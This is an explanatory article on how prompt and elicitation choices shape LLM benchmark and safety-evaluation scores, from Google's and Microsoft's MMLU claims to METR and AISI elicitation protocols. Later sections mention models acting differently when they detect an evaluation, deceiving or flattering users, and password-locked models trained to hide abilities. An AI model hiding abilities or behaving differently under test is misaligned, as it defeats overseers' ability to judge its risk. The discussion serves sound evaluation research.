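Google had measured GPT-4 with the new method, so it could have used that score. But its announcement used Google's own measurements of GPT-4 only where OpenAI had not reported a score. This rule compared Gemini's score with its best method to GPT-4's score with its ordinary one, even though the rule sounds neutral.

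The comparison with uncertainty routing is fairer, since each model had its own threshold. But routing added 5 points to Gemini's score and nothing to GPT-4's. This could reflect a real difference between the models, or Google could have developed the method by watching what helped Gemini. The appendix that compares the methods doesn't give the number of variants Google tried, so a reader can't tell which.

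Google itself ran GPT-4 on four other benchmarks in the report, with the same number of examples as Gemini. Gemini's leads on these were much smaller, from 0.3 points on MATH to 1.0 on a coding test.

#### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, published later that month, raised GPT-4's MMLU score by changing only how the model was prompted. It used Medprompt, a method first designed for medical questions, which combines several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Medprompt+, which added simpler prompts and a rule for combining the answers, reached 90.10%, just above Gemini's 90.04%.

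This is 3.7 points above the 86.4% in Google's comparison, so prompting alone could account for the whole headline gap. The difference was larger on MATH, where Microsoft measured 68.4% for GPT-4 without examples and Google had measured 52.9% with four. The two companies may have used different versions of GPT-4, which could explain part of the difference.

Elaborate prompting seems to matter less for models that reason before answering. According to *From Medprompt to o1*, a later Microsoft study, OpenAI's o1-preview, even without special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, and including demonstrations in the prompt made o1 perform worse.

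Newer models also bring other choices, such as an effort setting that controls how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first reported that the model did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated business. A correction changed this to "high". Since more effort was not better on this test, reporting only the best level means selecting among scores, just as reporting only the best prompt does.

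### What evaluators do now

One way to prevent favourable choices is to fix a rule for choosing prompts in advance. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 medical benchmarks and 61 models. It used each benchmark's original prompt, with minimal changes, where there was one. Otherwise it took a standard prompt from HELM or the LM Evaluation Harness, and it used its own only if neither program had one. Where a prompt didn't specify an answer format, it added one, along with a short instruction to reason step by step. All models received the same prompts, but each ran with its developer's recommended temperature and similar settings.

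Such a rule leaves an evaluator little room to favour a model, even by accident. But prompts written for older models may work poorly with new ones. A LessWrong post, *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities*, quotes advice to users that existing prompts are often too prescriptive for Fable.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, call a prompt optimized for each model and dataset "the best choice" but leave it for future work because they lacked the resources. Their 25 models and five datasets would have required up to 125 searches. They instead used the benchmark's own prompt where it had one and otherwise followed dataset developers or common practice. They ran their main experiments both with and without prompts.

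Developers who release a model often compare it with scores that other people measured. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, lists the source of every rival's score and warns that the comparison does not use a common setup. It also shows that scores for the same model vary between sources. Three organisations' reports give Qwen3.5-122B 92.92%, 90.36% and 89.48% on the 2025 AIME competition, a range of about one problem out of 30. The gap is larger on a test of multi-turn conversation, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29 in Nvidia's report and 45.34 on the benchmark owner's leaderboard.

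Published results often omit settings needed to rerun the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results, grouped them by model, benchmark and metric, and found at least one such setting missing in 96.5% of the groups. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had published results. In these pairs, the outside evaluators reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

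These figures are only indirect evidence about prompts, because the basic settings are the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. They may also overstate how often settings go unreported, since the database draws on leaderboards and converted logs, and a setting that a developer gives only in a PDF could count as missing. But if developers often leave out the temperature, which is a single number, they probably don't often list the prompts they rejected.

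Model cards, the standard summaries published with models, also don't require developers to disclose the set of prompts used. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation, notes this in a table comparing several documentation formats. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes separate "prompt cards" that would record a prompt's intended use, context and structure.

### What to disclose

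A much shorter list would cover what a reader needs to judge a score obtained with a chosen prompt:

- **The exact prompt.** Verma includes the demonstrations and their order, the format of the options and the scoring method. If a model grades the answers, *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends giving the grading prompts too. A small detail can matter a lot. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a placeholder in a cybersecurity benchmark's answer template confused four of ten models. Two returned mostly empty replies, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. Removing the placeholder fixed all four.
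- **The number of prompts tried.** This should include the rejected ones, since the winner's curse grows with the number tried.
- **The data used to choose.** This shows whether the test score needs correcting for the search. The number of labelled examples also matters to readers who have fewer.
- **The budget for each model.** A model whose prompt somebody tuned for a week has an advantage over one that ran with its default.
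- **The score under the default prompt.** This links the result to earlier ones and shows how much the chosen prompt added.
- **The spread over prompts.** The median and range over a stated pool tell readers what to expect if they write their own prompt. They also show whether the reported prompt is unusual.

Reporting the default score and the spread requires extra model calls, although methods such as PromptEval can estimate the spread from a small share of those calls. The evaluator can report the other items in a few sentences if they kept a record of the search.

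#### Checking one claim

The grades below apply the list to Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra on MMLU by 90.10% to 90.04%. They use the scale of disclosed, partial and absent from *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). The scale is strict, and naming a benchmark without its version counts only as partial. The grades cover only Microsoft's post, which links to a code repository with more detail.

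| Item | What the post provides | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | A link to scripts for repeating the results, but Medprompt+ needed confidence scores that were not yet public | Partial |
| Number tried | Scores for three versions, but no total | Partial |
| Data used to choose | Nothing, and all three scores are on the complete MMLU | Absent |
| Budget for each model | "Just a couple of days" for GPT-4 on all benchmarks; Gemini's score is Google's own | Partial |
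| Default score | 86.4% with five examples | Disclosed |
| Spread over prompts | Nothing for ordinary prompts | Absent |

The missing information about the data matters most because the lead is only 0.06 points, or about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. If the two systems disagreed on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap would be 0.27 points, more than four times the lead. If the three versions of Medprompt were equally good and each pair also disagreed on 10% of the questions, picking the one that did best on the test questions would add 0.16 points to the reported score on average.

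The budgets were also unequal, and testing on more questions would not fix that. Microsoft developed its method on GPT-4 and never ran it on Gemini, while Google ran its own method on both models. The post is good evidence that GPT-4 could reach about 90% with many calls per question. To find out which model was better, someone would have had to choose the settings on questions outside the test, then run both companies' methods on both models.

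## Safety evaluations, where the prompt can make a model look safer

Google and Microsoft both gained from prompts that raised their models' scores. In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, developers hope for a low score, because a model that scores above a set threshold needs stronger safeguards. A weak prompt therefore makes the model look safer than it is, whether or not anyone intended it.

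The relevant score here is the one from the best prompt, because the question is what the model can do for someone who looks for a good prompt. The variable model from the earlier example averages 70%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between prompts. Suppose the threshold is 77%. An evaluator who tries four random prompts has an 85% chance of seeing only scores below the threshold, even if each score is measured without error, while a user who tries 100 has a 98% chance of finding at least one above it.

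The winner's curse biases the measured score in the opposite direction from a short search, towards caution, but evaluators can't rely on the two effects to cancel out. They still need fresh questions for the final score.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a 2025 guide from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers many techniques besides rewording the prompt, including giving the model tools such as a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and running the model inside a scaffold (software that guides it through repeated steps). According to the guide, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. That range applies to elicitation in general and doesn't measure the effect of rewording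 an instruction.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score every model by the same criteria, but allows prompts to differ between models when the goal is to elicit what each model can do.

METR (2024), a research organisation that tests advanced models, published a step-by-step procedure. The evaluator gives the model good tools and basic training in following instructions, studies its failures on development tasks, and sorts them into three groups:

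- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability and have a fix that would work on almost any task. One example is a bug that cuts off the task instructions. Refusals also belong here.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that could cause problems on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could hurt elsewhere.

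On the final test, the evaluator repairs any spurious failure and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success. Real failures count as failures if the evaluator made a good-faith effort to fix them on the development tasks. Tradeoffs can be treated as either spurious or real failures, but the evaluator must at least have tried to fix the most important ones during development.

Counting a failed run as a success makes sense in a safety evaluation because a determined user would fix the problem. It would be indefensible in a test of a finished product, where the user has to live with the failure. METR also warns that choosing which runs to exclude or repeat should not lower the total score, and it treats a much lower score afterward as evidence of gaming. It describes its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet done a full evaluation this way.

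### What developers promise and disclose

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of 12 AI companies. Seven cover elicitation, with commitments of varying strength. OpenAI aims to approximate what an adversary could get from the model by testing a version that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. Microsoft lists prompt optimization among its methods and says the effort should reflect the resources of the people it is worried about. Google DeepMind says only that it seeks to give the model appropriate scaffolding and other aids.

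The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, calls for elicitation that is at least state of the art and mentions prompt engineering as one technique. None of these passages sets a minimum number of prompts, hours or tokens, so two developers could both comply after very different amounts of work.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current version requires a risk report every three to six months that includes the capability evaluations, with results, for each model the report covers. It also commits the company to making a significant effort to investigate the case that its models are dangerous.

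Companies have sometimes disclosed weak elicitation. In an October 2024 review, included in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of having substantially underestimated model capabilities to be low and began tracking such gaps. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

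The disclosure is useful, but estimating the risk doesn't replace rerunning the tests. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning can change scores a lot, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on HELM's medical calculations.

### How large the gap can be

The clearest published measurements concern the token budget, the amount of text a model may process and write before the evaluator stops it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models on the same tasks with increasing budgets. Some of its results use the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

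| Test | Token budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, latest models | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Software engineering | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |

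About 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In one larger exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A small token budget hides the most worrying abilities first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that the tokens needed grow roughly in proportion to the time a person would take, or somewhat more slowly. A budget 20 times larger extended the latest models' time horizon about sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit, the increase would have been at least 20-fold, so many of the remaining failures probably have other causes.

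The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Across models from the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A developer that always tests with the same small budget could therefore underestimate what both its current model and its next one can do.

These experiments changed the budget but not the instruction, so they don't measure how much a better prompt would add. Some of the gains may also be hard to get in practice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper on this work, let models submit answers repeatedly, in some cases with minimal feedback on whether an answer was correct. A real user might not have that feedback. The paper recommends reporting capability at a range of budgets and comparing models at matched budgets.

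### Tests of tendencies

Other safety tests measure what a model tends to do, such as deceive or flatter its users. For these, the average over realistic prompts is more informative than the result from the best or worst prompt, as long as the evaluator also reports the spread. A prompt that orders the model to lie mainly tests obedience, and one that stresses honesty may hide a tendency to deceive that appears in ordinary use.

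The average can hide a rare problem. Suppose a model deceives its user under only one realistic prompt in a thousand. It would deceive users in about 1,000 of a million conversations, but a test with ten random prompts would miss the problem 99% of the time.

A prompt can also make a model look safer by resembling a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests an evaluation. The model may detect such a cue without mentioning it, so a check that relies on reading its replies can miss the problem.

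#### A small study of misalignment tests

Participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, measured the effect of prompt wording in a five-day project described on LessWrong in 2026. They tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, on honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the starting prompts, from typos and formatting to changes of sentiment, and other language models scored the replies.

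The participants found no clear evidence that more capable models were less affected or that deeper changes had larger effects than superficial ones, though they had expected both. Effects were inconsistent across models and tests, and a pattern in one model generally did not appear in others.

The main exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy scores. The effect was larger for less capable models, though mostly because of the weaker Llama models. The participants acknowledge that they picked this result out of many. The 26 variations and three tests give 78 average effects, and about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

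Wording seemed to matter overall. In the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more when the prompt changed than when the same prompt was repeated. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but less clearly.

The study was too small to show whether the effects really are inconsistent. It used only two starting prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. Each starting prompt was run 20 times and each variation four times. For one model, the honesty score for a variation comes from eight yes-or-no verdicts, and the score for the original wording comes from 40. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 19 points, so a real change of 10 or 20 points would be easy to miss. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, which left little room for change in one direction.

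More repetitions would reduce this noise, but two starting prompts would still not represent real use. The final run cost about $80. At the same rate, a version with 50 starting prompts per test would cost around $1,700, which a developer about to release a model could afford.

### When to stop searching

A better prompt may exist even if an evaluator's search fails to find one. If an evaluator tries 100 prompts drawn at random from a pool and none crosses the threshold, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the pool would cross it. But if 1% would, the evaluator had a 37% chance of missing them all, and a user who tries 300 random prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Users with a prompt optimizer may do better than random draws.

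Under METR's procedure, the evaluator stops once every spurious failure on the development tasks has a remedy and they have addressed every other major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing. This rule is practical, but it depends on recognising which failures have an easy fix.

AISI is working on a way to find "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, and performance was still rising at the largest budgets.

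If a model's success rate levels off as its token budget grows, that is reassuring only about the prompt and scaffold tested. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model often used up its tokens on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, yet a much larger budget barely improved its success rate. The report suggests that the model may have been using its tokens unproductively. A different prompt or scaffold might have made better use of them.

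A search over prompts can also seem to have stopped improving when it is only improving more slowly. If the prompts' accuracies are normally distributed, going from 4 to 16 random prompts raises the expected best accuracy by 0.74 standard deviations. Raising it by another 0.74 standard deviations takes 84 more prompts.

Fixing the search budget in advance is safer, because a team that can stop at any time may stop when the score looks reassuring. The International Network's guidance recommends preregistration, in which evaluators document and approve their experiments before testing a model. The plan could include the number of prompts, the token budget and the conditions for extending the search.

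OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees but objects that these tests are meant to find an upper bound. A release decision does need an upper bound, but trying more prompts cannot establish one on its own. A developer can instead leave a margin below the threshold, or act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI took the second approach in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra.

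METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to find one. The declaration is more credible if the second team fails, particularly if it used different methods, whereas a success shows that the first search was inadequate.

Evaluators can also test the elicitation method on a model whose abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* does this with models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A method that fails to reveal the hidden ability is too weak to support a claim of safety, but even one that succeeds could miss an ability that nobody deliberately trained the model to hide.
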